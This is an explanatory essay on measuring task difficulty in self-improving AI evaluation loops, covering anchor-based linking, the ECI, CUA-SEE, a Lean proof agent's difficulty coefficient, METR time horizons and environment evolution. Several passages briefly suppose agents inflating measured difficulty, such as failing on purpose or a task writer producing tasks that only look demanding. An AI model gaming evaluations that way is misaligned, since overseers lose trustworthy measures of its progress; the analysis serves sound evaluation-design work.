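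The joined scale allows comparisons that no single benchmark could support. Recent models would all score near the top on WinoGrande, and early models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so neither benchmark can separate models across the full range. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty connect the two. Ho and colleagues included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so that there would be enough overlap.

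They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on these, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so a large change in the estimated difficulty barely alters the predicted scores. A co-evolving system would have this problem constantly, since its newest test always has the fewest good results. The overestimate would also bias the results toward the designer's claim that the latest test is the hardest.

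Ho and colleagues point out that when each benchmark is represented by one average score, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the fit without adding any data. Fitting to results for individual tasks would avoid this, but many benchmarks don't publish them. A self-improving loop can use them because it records every attempt at every task.

The Epoch Capabilities Index developed from this work and now uses a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each ability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record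 of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Its 24-point lead over GPT-5 is larger than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the scale is arbitrary and that only comparisons between models are meaningful. It adds that a model's score can shift when results for other models are added, because each fit uses the whole table. A designer who tracks a loop this way should therefore refit its entire history each time. Taking round 3's value from an old fit and round 9's from a new one would mix two slightly different scales.

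Scores near 0% or 100% remain a problem. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, fall between 10% and 90%. Its statistical model can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the results depend on that choice. A score of 99% has log-odds of 4.6 and 99.9% has 6.9, and a perfect result on a finite test can't show which is closer to the model's true success rate.

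Evidence also suggests that a single ability score is not enough to describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of Python repair tasks, and worse on GeoBench, which tests recognising places in images. They cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found two main patterns. One was general capability, and the other, which he named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Newer models differ in similar ways. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. These gaps may be within the uncertainty of the estimates. Even so, if a loop's new tasks shifted from mathematics to software, a single index would show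 the shift only as a change in difficulty.

### Harder tasks for a mixed group of agents

The designer of a changing test can plan how its versions overlap, while published benchmarks overlap only by accident. In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the same five agents on every version of a test. Their system, CUA-SEE, started from 100 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs such as a browser or a spreadsheet. It rewrote each task over four rounds but kept the task's main requirement, so every later task could be traced back to an original.

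Three of the agents, Kimi-K2.6, Seed-2.1-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash, guided the rewriting. CUA-SEE compared their attempts at each task to decide whether the task was easy for all of them, hard for all of them, useful for telling them apart, or unreliable. A task therefore did not count as hard just because one agent struggled with it. The other two agents, Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5, took every test but had no influence on the tasks.

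The table gives their average scores, which include partial credit. The last column gives the drop in log-odds, calculated as if the scores were pass rates. This roughly approximates an item response fit.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Drop in log-odds, rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 64.8 | 66.6 | 53.6 | 0.47 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 61.7 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 0.69 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 61.2 | 57.2 | 49.3 | 0.48 |
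| Qwen-3.7-Plus (no influence) | 59.5 | 61.3 | 46.1 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 (no influence) | 56.0 | 58.3 | 44.0 | 0.48 |

Between rounds 1 and 4, the average score of all five agents fell from 60.6 to 47.5. The two agents that had no influence on the rewriting lost about as much as the three that guided it, so the tasks did not become harder merely by targeting those three. This is good evidence that the round-4 test was harder for agents of this kind. The evidence for round 2 is less clear, since three agents scored higher than in round 1 and two scored lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new features in that round suited some agents better than others.

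Scores fell even more between the original OSWorld tasks and round 1, with Kimi dropping from 89.0 to 64.8. That drop is hard to interpret because the graders also changed. The original tasks used OSWorld's own graders, while the later ones used new programs that check several requirements and give partial credit.

The step limit also added an unknown amount to the measured difficulty. Every agent had at most 50 steps per task, and by round 4 Qwen was using 47.1 on average, so it must often have been at or near the limit. The same tasks might have looked considerably easier with 100 steps. If so, the measurement would still be valid, since the limit is part of the test, but some of the failures would be failures to finish within 50 steps.

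### The Lean proof agent and its difficulty coefficient

CUA-SEE's agents stayed the same while the tasks changed, but in a self-improving loop both change. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent at a time as the anchor to try to keep scores comparable. The agent writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It rewrites its own prompts, tools and working procedure, while the underlying language model stays the same. A proof counts only if Lean accepts it, so the grader never changes.

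The test contains 76 theorems at three levels. At the start, 27 were one-step exercises written for the project, 46 came from miniF2F (a collection of competition mathematics), and 3 came from PutnamBench (problems from a very difficult university competition). The first agent, called the seed, solved 28 of the 76.

After each generation, the best new agent becomes the champion. If it solves more than 30% of the test, the system retires up to six tasks that every agent in that generation solved. If the champion solves at least 70% of the tasks at a retired task's level, the replacement comes from the next level up; otherwise, it comes from the same level. The system counts a replacement as unsolved until an agent tries it, and recalculates the champion's solve rate after every swap.

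Suppose a champion solves 20 of the 27 exercises, or 74%, and the system retires six of them. It replaces the first with a miniF2F problem, which leaves the champion with 19 of 26 exercises, still above 70%. It also replaces the next three with miniF2F problems, which leaves the champion with 16 of 23, just under 70%, so it replaces the last two with new exercises. The rule therefore prevents the test from getting much harder in a single step.

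Next, the champion takes the new test, and the system updates a difficulty coefficient c, which starts at 1:

c_new = c_old × r_old / r_new,

where r_old and r_new are the champion's pass rates on the old and new tests. (If r_new is below 10%, the formula uses 10%.) Multiplying any agent's pass rate by the current coefficient gives its adjusted score. The champion's adjusted score is the same before and after the change by construction. The system also uses adjusted scores to choose parents, so an error in the coefficient affects the search as well as the progress chart.

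The coefficient increased on eleven occasions over 15 generations, rising from 1.00 to 3.17. Li and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how much harder the current test is than the original.

### What the coefficient can and cannot show

The coefficient can more than triple without any harder level of task. Suppose the champion solves 30 of the 76 tasks. The system retires six tasks that every agent solved and replaces them with six from the same levels, of which the champion solves three. The champion now solves 27, so the coefficient rises by a factor of 30/27, or about 1.11. If later champions get back to 30 before each further swap, eleven swaps multiply the coefficient by (30/27)¹¹, or about 3.2.

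Each new test in this illustration is harder for the current agents, because it replaces tasks they always solve with tasks they solve half the time. It may not be harder for other agents, since the current ones may have become good at the particular tasks in the test without getting better at the level as a whole. An outside agent that solves half of any set of tasks at these levels would solve 38 of the original 76 tasks and 38 of the last 76, even though the last test is more than three times as hard according to the coefficient.

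The real run can't have followed this pattern all the way. The pool started with only 25 unused exercises and 11 unused miniF2F problems, enough for six full swaps, which would raise the coefficient to about 1.9. Eleven full swaps would also have needed PutnamBench problems. So the real test probably got harder, but the coefficient doesn't show how much of its rise came from harder levels.

Choosing the highest scorer as the anchor biases the coefficient upward. The champion is the best of up to three new agents, and its score is partly luck. Li and colleagues report that the language model's output was unstable on borderline problems, even with its randomness setting at zero. Suppose three equally good agents each solve 24 tasks every time and another 12 tasks half the time. They average 30, but the best of the three will average about 31.5. On a retest, that agent will average 30, even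 if no task has changed. The coefficient therefore rises by about 5%, and eleven such updates would bring it to about 1.7. New agents' scores are multiplied by this inflated coefficient, which gives those agents an advantage over older ones when parents are chosen.

Using ratios can also make adjusted scores too high. With a coefficient of 3.17, any agent that solves 32% of the current test gets an adjusted score above 1, which would mean it could solve more tasks than the original test contains. The final champion, c144, solved 23 of 76 tasks, so its adjusted score is 0.96, or 73 of the original 76. That is hard to believe, because it solved only 45% of a held-out test of 244 other miniF2F problems. If it did equally well on the 46 miniF2F problems in the original test and solved all 30 other tasks, its total would be about 51.

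The held-out test directly checks the adjusted scores. The table combines the pass rates Li and colleagues report with the coefficient they list for each generation.

| Agent | Generation | Solved out of 76 | Coefficient | Adjusted score | Held-out pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 12.7% |
| c12 | 2 | 47 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| c52 | 9 | 25 | 2.07 | 0.68 | 11.9% |
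| c99 | 13 | 22 | 3.17 | 0.92 | 40.6% |
| c144 | 15 | 23 | 3.17 | 0.96 | 45.1% |

Agents c12 and c52 have almost the same adjusted score, but c12 solved more than three times as many held-out problems. The adjusted score of c52 was nearly twice the seed's, but c52 did no better than the seed on the held-out test. The held-out problems are all of one kind, so they may not reflect progress on the exercises or on PutnamBench. Still, a gap this large suggests that the coefficient did not achieve its main purpose, which was to make scores from different generations comparable.

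The agents' held-out pass rate rose from 12.7% for the seed to 45.1% for c144, while the best agent from a second run with a fixed test reached only 32.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the changing test, but the timing makes that doubtful. Agent c12 had already reached 38.9% in generation 2, when the coefficient had risen only once, so about four-fifths of the total gain came before the test had changed much. The later gain, from 38.9% to 45.1%, is about 1.4 standard errors, assuming the two results are independent.

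The comparison also favoured the changing test because Li and colleagues evaluated nine agents from its run on the held-out problems, but only two from the fixed test's run. Each condition had a single run, as they acknowledge, so ordinary variation between searches could explain much of the difference. Several runs of each kind would show whether the changing test helped.

### Linking through many anchors

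Li and colleagues already had most of the data for a stronger link. Each update replaces at most six of the 76 tasks, so the old and new tests share at least 70. An item response fit could use every agent's result on every task that ever appeared in the test. It would estimate each new task's difficulty from all the agents that attempt it, including later generations, and a champion's lucky passes would be a few results among thousands. The fit could then estimate how hard the final 76 tasks are compared with the original 76.

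Every agent in the generation solved the retired tasks, so the results from that generation give only an upper limit on their difficulty. Results from earlier, weaker agents that failed some of these tasks would help to place them more precisely on the scale.

Using many anchor tasks also protects against a bad one. In the invented table at the start of this section, task 2 was the only link. Suppose the round-10 agent passed it 80% of the time only because its training data contained the answer, and would otherwise have passed it 50% of the time. The agent would be no better than the round-1 agent, and task 3 would be no harder than task 2. The leak would have created all the apparent improvement and half of the apparent increase in difficulty. With 20 anchor tasks, a similar leak in one of them would move the average estimate by only 0.07, and would be easy to spot because the other 19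 would show no change.

A designer could rerun a small panel of agents after each update, as CUA-SEE does. The panel might include the seed, a few past champions, and some agents that took no part in the search. The outside agents are useful because the loop has never selected them for success on its tasks, so their scores would reveal the false rise in the illustration above. The panel also needs agents with a range of abilities. For example, the seed solved almost none of the PutnamBench problems, so its scores could not show whether one set of them was harder than another.

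An easy improvement is to run the champion again on the old test before comparing it with the new one. Its original winning score would be used only to select it, and both r_old and r_new would come from fresh attempts. This removes the bias from luck, though the link between the tests would still depend on one agent's strengths and weaknesses.

Anchors become less useful as agents improve, so a long run needs new ones, each linked to the last, and the errors in these links accumulate. If each link has an independent error of 5%, the total after eleven links is about 17%, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But a 5% error that is always upward, such as the error from picking a champion whose score was raised by luck, grows to about 70% over the same links. A designer should therefore remove even small biases before collecting more data to reduce random error.

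More anchors can't produce a single difficulty when a test becomes easier for some agents and harder for others. In CUA-SEE's second round, three agents gained about two points each and the other two lost about four and seven. The average fell by about one point, which on its own would suggest a slightly harder test. More attempts would make that average more precise, but they wouldn't make the change the same for every agent.

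## Measuring difficulty from the task itself

All the measures so far depend on agents attempting the task. They can't rank tasks that every agent fails, and some also rise when the agent gets worse. A designer who could work out difficulty from the task itself would avoid both problems.

Measures of *agent-independent difficulty* make no reference to the agent in training. They differ mainly in what they use instead: the settings of a program that generates problems, the length of a solution, the time people take, or how common the necessary skills are.

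### Generators with adjustable settings

The simplest case is a program that generates problems of adjustable difficulty. One such program generates chain sums, such as 512 − 307 + 846, with a chosen number of terms and digits per term. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) gave a small language model eight attempts at each sum. Its pass rate was 93% with three terms of three digits, 56% with six terms of six digits, and 7% with ten terms of ten digits. Every increase in either setting lowered the pass rate.

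Difficulty also rises fairly evenly. Raising both settings by one lowers the model's log-odds of passing by about 0.78 between three and six, and by about 0.71 between six and ten. Hiss and colleagues then checked whether other features, such as the share of subtractions or the size of the largest running total, made some six-term, six-digit sums harder than others. The pass rate stayed between 55% and 63% in every group, so the two settings account for most of the difference in difficulty for this model.

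In the earlier example, where a loop holds its agent's pass rate on multiplication problems at 50%, a record of the digit count would show immediately whether the problems had grown or shrunk, and the agent can't change that count by failing.

However, raising a setting meant to control difficulty does not always make a problem harder. In satisfiability puzzles, a solver has to find true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque showed in 1992 that random puzzles with three variables per condition are hardest at about 4.3 conditions per variable. With many more conditions, a solver soon runs into a contradiction and can stop. Difficulty also depends on the agent's tools. For an agent with a calculator, ten-digit sums are no harder than three-digit ones. Most of the work that designers care about has no such setting. For example, nobody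 knows what to adjust to make a software repair twice as hard.

### The length of the shortest solution

A more general approach measures how much searching it would take to find a solution. Leonid Levin described the underlying search method in 1973. It tries every possible program and gives shorter programs more of the running time, so that a program of ℓ bits gets a share of 2^(−ℓ). If that program needs t steps to solve the task, the whole search takes about 2^ℓ × t steps. The logarithm of this cost is

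ℓ + log₂ t,

and the task's difficulty is the smallest value that any successful program achieves. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 30. A 25-bit program that runs for 8 steps scores 28, so the search would find it four times sooner even though it is longer.

In the late 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo turned this idea into tests made of letter-series puzzles, each with a computed complexity. People did worse on the more complex puzzles. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) extends the definition to tasks whose solution is a rule for choosing actions.

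If difficulty were only the length of the shortest program that solves the task, no algorithm could compute it in general. Some shorter program might still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish. Including the running time makes difficulty computable in principle, because the search can abandon any program that has run too long. The search is still infeasible in practice. Finding a 100-bit program, which is shorter than 13 characters of text, would take about 10³⁰ steps. The result also depends on the programming language, since a solution that is short in one may be long in another.

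Designers therefore use stand-ins, such as the number of steps in a worked answer, the number of lines in an accepted software patch, or the number of moves in the best known plan. A known solution gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. A bigger problem is that agents use what they learned in training instead of searching blindly. A language model may easily reproduce a 300-line program it has seen many times but fail to find a five-line proof that nobody has published.

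### Human completion time

People also bring knowledge to a task, so the time they take may be a better guide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates each model by its *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's human time t is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs each model several times per task and fits

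log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t,

where α and β describe the model. This resembles item response theory, except that difficulty comes from a stopwatch instead of the agents' results. The horizon is the time at which the log-odds are zero, or 2^(α/β). With a β of 0.6, for example, a model with a two-hour horizon would pass 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, and GPT-5's is about two hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks. The measured growth in horizons depends partly on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

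Two tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passes about a third, always fails about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Longer tasks are harder on average, but difficulty does not rise at a steady rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks by fitting a curve instead of a straight line, and found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Replacing three-minute tasks with 30-minute ones would therefore make a test only slightly harder for models, while replacing 30-minute tasks with five-hour ones would make it much harder, even though both changes multiply the human time by ten.

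Human time may be a poor guide outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which human time only weakly predicted models' success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's people also lack the background an employee would have, so a two-hour METR task is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for someone who already knows the code.

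The times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is reassuring for a changing test, because an error that affects all times equally cancels out when comparing an old test with a new one. An error that grows with difficulty would not cancel out, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

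METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new test includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. Timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, and a self-improving loop can write more tasks in a day than METR has timed in total, so the loop's designer would have to estimate the times, probably with a language model.

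### Rated demands and model-assigned labels

Human time puts every task on a single scale, even when tasks require different abilities. In 2025, Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed rating each task on 18 scales instead. These include quantitative reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and how atypical the task is. A guide describes what each level from 0 to 5 requires, and a language model uses it to rate the tasks. The researchers applied the scales to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

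Such a profile could explain the earlier disagreement between agents P and Q. Suppose task X needs level 4 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in specialist knowledge, while Y needs the reverse. An agent that reasons well but knows little will find Y harder, and an agent with the opposite strengths will find X harder. Replacing X with Y would raise the demand for specialist knowledge and lower the demand for quantitative reasoning.

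The method assumes that a rater can recognise what a task requires by reading it. A rater may miss an obscure trap in the task, or a grader that rejects correct answers. If the loop rewards the task writer for high ratings, the writer may learn to produce tasks that look demanding, whether or not they are.

A question's appearance can be a poor guide to its difficulty. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, An and Wang (2026) had two small language models write multiple-choice questions for in-class university quizzes, each labelled easy, medium or hard. Questions with harder labels had longer text, longer answer options and more digits, but the labels had almost no relationship with how often students answered incorrectly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06 over 311 questions and 7,888 answers.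 Questions with longer options were slightly easier.

About 70% of the questions were so easy that every student got them right, which limits how high the correlation could be but doesn't explain a figure as low as 0.06. If the models had labelled every question that anyone missed as hard, the correlation would have been nearly 0.8. Chance errors would lower this somewhat, as each question had only about 25 answers. Stronger models with a detailed rating guide may do better. Still, a loop that asks a model to "write a harder problem" without checking that the result is harder relies on the same kind of label.

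### Environment evolution

*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to raise difficulty without reference to the agent being trained. The Tencent team trains agents to use a computer's command line. Each *environment* consists of an instruction, a set of files and programs, and tests that check the result. Co-evolving systems usually base new environments on the agent's failures. Fan and colleagues argue that this targets one model's weaknesses, and that useful tasks run out as failures become rare.

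They describe a solution as a series of steps, each consisting of a *scenario* (the situation that the agent faces) and a *skill* (what it has to do there). A step is hard if the scenario is unusual for this kind of goal, or if the necessary skill is rarely used in that scenario. For a goal g, with scenario s and skill k at each step, the difficulty is

D = Σ [ −log p(s | g) − log p(k | s, g) ],

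where the sum runs over all the steps. The probabilities come from a *reference distribution*, which is meant to reflect what is common in the world at large, not what one model tends to do. The example below uses invented probabilities and logarithms to base 2, which give the difficulty in bits.

| Step in restoring a website | Probability of scenario | Probability of skill | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
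| Read an error log | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 bits |
| Repair a damaged database | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5 bits |
| Restart the website | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 bits |

The total is 9 bits. Adding a step, choosing a rarer scenario or requiring a rarer skill would each increase it. For example, if the repair needed a skill with probability 1/32 instead of 1/4, the total would be 12 bits.

This is closely related to Levin's measure. In information theory, an efficient code describes an event with probability p in −log₂ p bits. D is therefore the length of the solution in a code that gives common moves short descriptions. A long but familiar procedure can have a low D, which avoids one weakness of counting lines or steps.

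But D can overstate the difficulty of an environment with several solutions because, like a known solution's length, it describes only one route. With eight separate routes of 9 bits each, the chance of following one of the eight would be 8/2⁹, or 1/64, so the difficulty would be 6 bits rather than 9.

Fan and colleagues define an agent's *weakness* by recalculating each step's difficulty with the agent's own probabilities and counting only the excess over the reference. Suppose an agent uses the right repair skill with probability 1/32, compared with 1/4 in the reference. The database step then takes 8 bits for this agent instead of 5, so its weakness there is 3 bits. If it always restarts the website correctly, that step takes 1 bit instead of 2, but its weakness there is zero rather than −1. The agent's own difficulty is 2 + 8 + 1 = 11 bits, while the reference difficulty plus weakness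 is 9 + 3 = 12 bits. The two parts therefore don't always add up to the difficulty the agent faces.

The system uses one model to write out the expected steps for an existing environment and edit them by adding steps, replacing a scenario or replacing a skill. Another model reviews the plan, and a third makes the changes. The system accepts a new environment only if a reference solution succeeds, an empty solution fails, and a reviewer finds the environment sound under written quality rules. If a plan or its repairs fail, the system tries another kind of edit, and it stops only when all three kinds have failed.

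The reference solution proves that some series of commands passes the tests, but an agent may still be unable to work out what to do from the instruction, because the solution's writer may know about requirements that the instruction leaves out. The quality rules are supposed to catch such cases. During development, people also reviewed accepted environments and turned any problems they found into new rules.

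### Fifteen generations

Fan and colleagues started with 500 environments and evolved them for 15 generations at each of three effort levels. Low effort allows a change to one step, high effort to several consecutive steps, and max effort to any part of the solution. Three models that were not in training (Tencent's Hy4 preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) then each attempted every environment eight times.

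At low effort, the models needed more and more turns, but their pass rates fluctuated and never reached zero. Fan and colleagues suggest that repeated edits to the same step may partly undo each other. At high and max effort, the pass rates fell steadily to zero, sooner at max. Agreement among three models from different developers is good evidence that these environments became harder for current models in general. Claude Opus 5 is not fully independent, because the starting set included only environments that it passed in at most four of eight attempts.

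The number of turns did not track the pass rate well, so an environment can take longer without being harder to the same degree. In a separate test at high effort, adding steps lowered Claude Opus 5's pass rate the most in one generation, by 7.1 points, compared with 4.7 for a new scenario and 4.0 for a new skill. But adding steps increased the number of turns the least, by 9.4, compared with 13.5 for a new scenario and 12.5 for a new skill.

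In the longer version of this test, the pass rate fell by an average of 4.8 points per generation over 15 generations of added steps, or 72 points in total. But when the team selected the starting environments, Claude Opus 5 had passed none of them more than half the time, and a pass rate of at most 50% can't fall by 72 points. Both figures can be right only if the starting environments were much easier on fresh attempts, or if the set of environments or the conditions changed along the way.

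Fan and colleagues stopped at 15 generations because pass rates can't register further increases in difficulty once they reach zero. A measure that doesn't need successful attempts would be most useful here, since it could show whether generation 15 is harder than generation 12. However, they report pass rates and turns but no values of D. They used the formula to decide what kinds of edits to make, but their evidence that the edits worked is still that models failed more often.

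They also trained two open models on the evolved environments and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of command-line tasks. Training works through each series of environments in order and moves on when the agent succeeds in at least seven of eight attempts. The generation an agent has reached therefore shows its progress, which a constant pass rate can't do, as long as later generations really are harder.

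| Model | Gain from environment evolution | Best score | Best score with co-evolution | Best score with combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14.4 points | 71.5% | 62.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 18.0 points | 64.9% | 55.1% | 52.8% |

The last column is for training on environments made by merging two or three that the agent had failed. All three methods used the same number of training environments and the same model to write them. The team used the benchmark to pick each method's best checkpoint, which probably makes all the scores slightly too high, but leads of nearly nine and ten points over co-evolution are too large to dismiss for that reason. These results show that the environments were good training material, but a well-ordered set of varied tasks could produce the same gains even if D didn't measure difficulty.

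### How independent is the reference distribution?

Whether the difficulty measure is independent of the agent depends on where its probabilities come from. Fan and colleagues propose that a research agent could estimate them by searching the web. The estimates would then depend on which searches a language model chose and how it turned the results into probabilities, so another model might give different estimates for the same step.

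The arrangement is safest when the research agent and the agent in training are different models. Fan and colleagues plan future experiments in which a single model both builds the environments and learns from them. If that model also estimated the probabilities, it might rate a skill as rare because it had never learned it. Its own weakness would then count as difficulty, which the formula is meant to prevent. After training, it might rate the same skill as common, and an unchanged environment would then appear easier.

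The web is also an imperfect record of what is common. People write about strange failures more readily than about routine work, and what they write changes over time. If the environments become popular and people publish solutions, the scenarios in those environments will look more common in the next round's estimates. A designer can prevent that drift by estimating the probabilities once and reusing them throughout.

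Even with fixed probabilities, D depends on how a model divides the solution into steps. For example, a single scenario in which a server is down and its disk is full, with a probability of 1/8, takes 3 bits. The same situation takes 4 bits if it is split into two scenarios with a probability of 1/4 each. The formula evaluates each scenario only against the goal, so it doesn't account for the fact that a full disk often brings down a server.

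A direct test would have research agents from several developers estimate D for the 15 generations. If their estimates agreed, and D predicted pass rates in the generations that models can still sometimes solve, it would be reasonable to trust D for the later generations too. Without such a test, the reference distribution still depends on the model that estimates it, though not on the agent in training.

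### Predicting difficulty before any attempt

A designer can use past results to learn which task features correlate with difficulty, instead of deriving a formula. Krsteski and Meyer fitted an item response model to 17 benchmarks, then trained a predictor to estimate the resulting task difficulties from each task's description, without running an agent on the task.

The most useful single type of feature was *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes out its reasoning about the task. A small language model then reads this text, and its entropy at each point is high if many next words seem plausible and low if one seems nearly certain. The full predictor also uses four more reading models, the disagreements among all five, and details of the task's text and benchmark.

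| Features | Rank correlation, known benchmarks | Rank correlation, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The middle column gives results when the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and the last column gives results when it had trained on none of the benchmark's tasks. In a variant of the experiment with slightly higher correlations, the predictor identified the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on known benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The new tasks in a self-improving loop may differ a lot from the old ones, so the figures for unseen benchmarks are probably the better guide.

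Researchers sometimes report a much more impressive number for such predictors, the *AUC*, which is how often a successful attempt gets a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. As mentioned in the previous section, giving every task the same difficulty produces an AUC of 0.715, because the prediction also includes the agent's ability. Krsteski and Meyer show that giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty raises the AUC to 0.806, even though this doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Randomly shuffling the difficulties gives 0.610. An AUC of 0.8 may therefore show only that the predictor can separate strong agents from weak ones and hard benchmarks from easy ones.

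Krsteski and Meyer predict each task's difficulty relative to the average for its own benchmark. If a designer treated each round's test as a new benchmark, the average difficulty would be zero in every round, no matter how much harder the tasks became. Pooling the tasks from all rounds would avoid this. The predictor also learns from agents' past results, so even a perfect one would only give the difficulty for agents like those.

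The predictor is attractive because it takes much less computation than attempting the tasks. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would use about 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), compared with about 4 million for their features. At its present accuracy, the predictor can help choose which new tasks to try first, but actual attempts are still needed to establish how hard they are.

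### The measures against the four demands

The table sets these measures, and those from the previous two sections, against the four demands from the opening section.

| Measure | Which test is harder, and under what reference | Comparable across rounds | Reflects the ability that matters | Resists inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent's pass rate | For that agent only | No | As well as the tasks do | No, failing raises it |
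| Difficulty linked through anchors | For the agents in the fit | Yes, while the anchors hold | One number can hide several abilities | Mostly, if outside agents take part |
| Generator settings | Unclear if one setting rises and another falls | Yes | Only for narrow families of problems | Yes, if the agent can't edit the generator |
| Shortest solution | Relative to a chosen language | Only through stand-ins | Ignores what agents already know | Yes, but padding can inflate stand-ins |
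| Human time | For the people timed | Yes, but unreliable above about 16 hours | Fairly well for self-contained software tasks | Yes, if people do the tasks |
| Rated demands | A profile, which may give no overall order | Yes, with a fixed guide and rater | The designer chooses the scales | Only if the rater sees past appearances |
| Reference distribution | Relative to what is common in the world | Yes, with saved probabilities | Untested | Only if a separate model estimates it |
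| Prediction before attempts | For agents like those in past data | Only if the designer pools the rounds | Weakly, especially on new kinds of task | Untested |
| Model-assigned labels | Under the model's own undefined standard | No | Almost no relationship in the classroom study | No, longer text can earn a harder label |

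## Stating when one test is harder than another

The measures so far give a task or test a number for its difficulty. A designer needs only an ordering to show that each new test is at least as hard as the last. An ordering is a rule that decides whether one test is at least as hard as another. A series of tests has *monotonic hardness* under a stated rule if each test after the first is at least as hard as the one before. Several rules are plausible, and they disagree about many pairs of tests.

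### Every agent in a group does no better

Take a stated group of agents G, and write s(g, A) for agent g's pass rate on test A. Test B is at least as hard as test A for this group if

s(g, B) ≤ s(g, A) for every agent g in G,

and strictly harder if at least one agent also does worse. The pass rates below are invented.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
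| Agent 2 | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Agent 3 | 30% | 30% | 20% |

Test B is harder than test A, because two agents do worse on B and the third does the same on both. Tests A and C can't be ranked this way, because agent 2 does better on C even though the average score is lower there (45%, compared with 53% on A).

If each test in a series meets this rule relative to the one before it, for the same group, the last test is at least as hard as the first. On CUA-SEE's rewritten computer-use tasks, all five agents scored lower in round 4 than in round 1, which meets the rule. But three agents scored higher in round 2 than in round 1 and two scored lower, so neither of those rounds counts as harder than the other, and the series did not have monotonic hardness.

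Often, neither of two tests is harder for every agent in a group. Suppose two tests are about equally hard overall, and each agent is equally likely to do better on either one, independently of the others. Five agents will all do better on the same test only 6% of the time, and ten agents only 0.2% of the time. Real agents resemble one another, so this happens more often with them. But adding an agent to the group can only undo an ordering, never create one. A designer can therefore make the claim that one test is harder easier to support by testing fewer agents, so the claim has to state which agents were tested.

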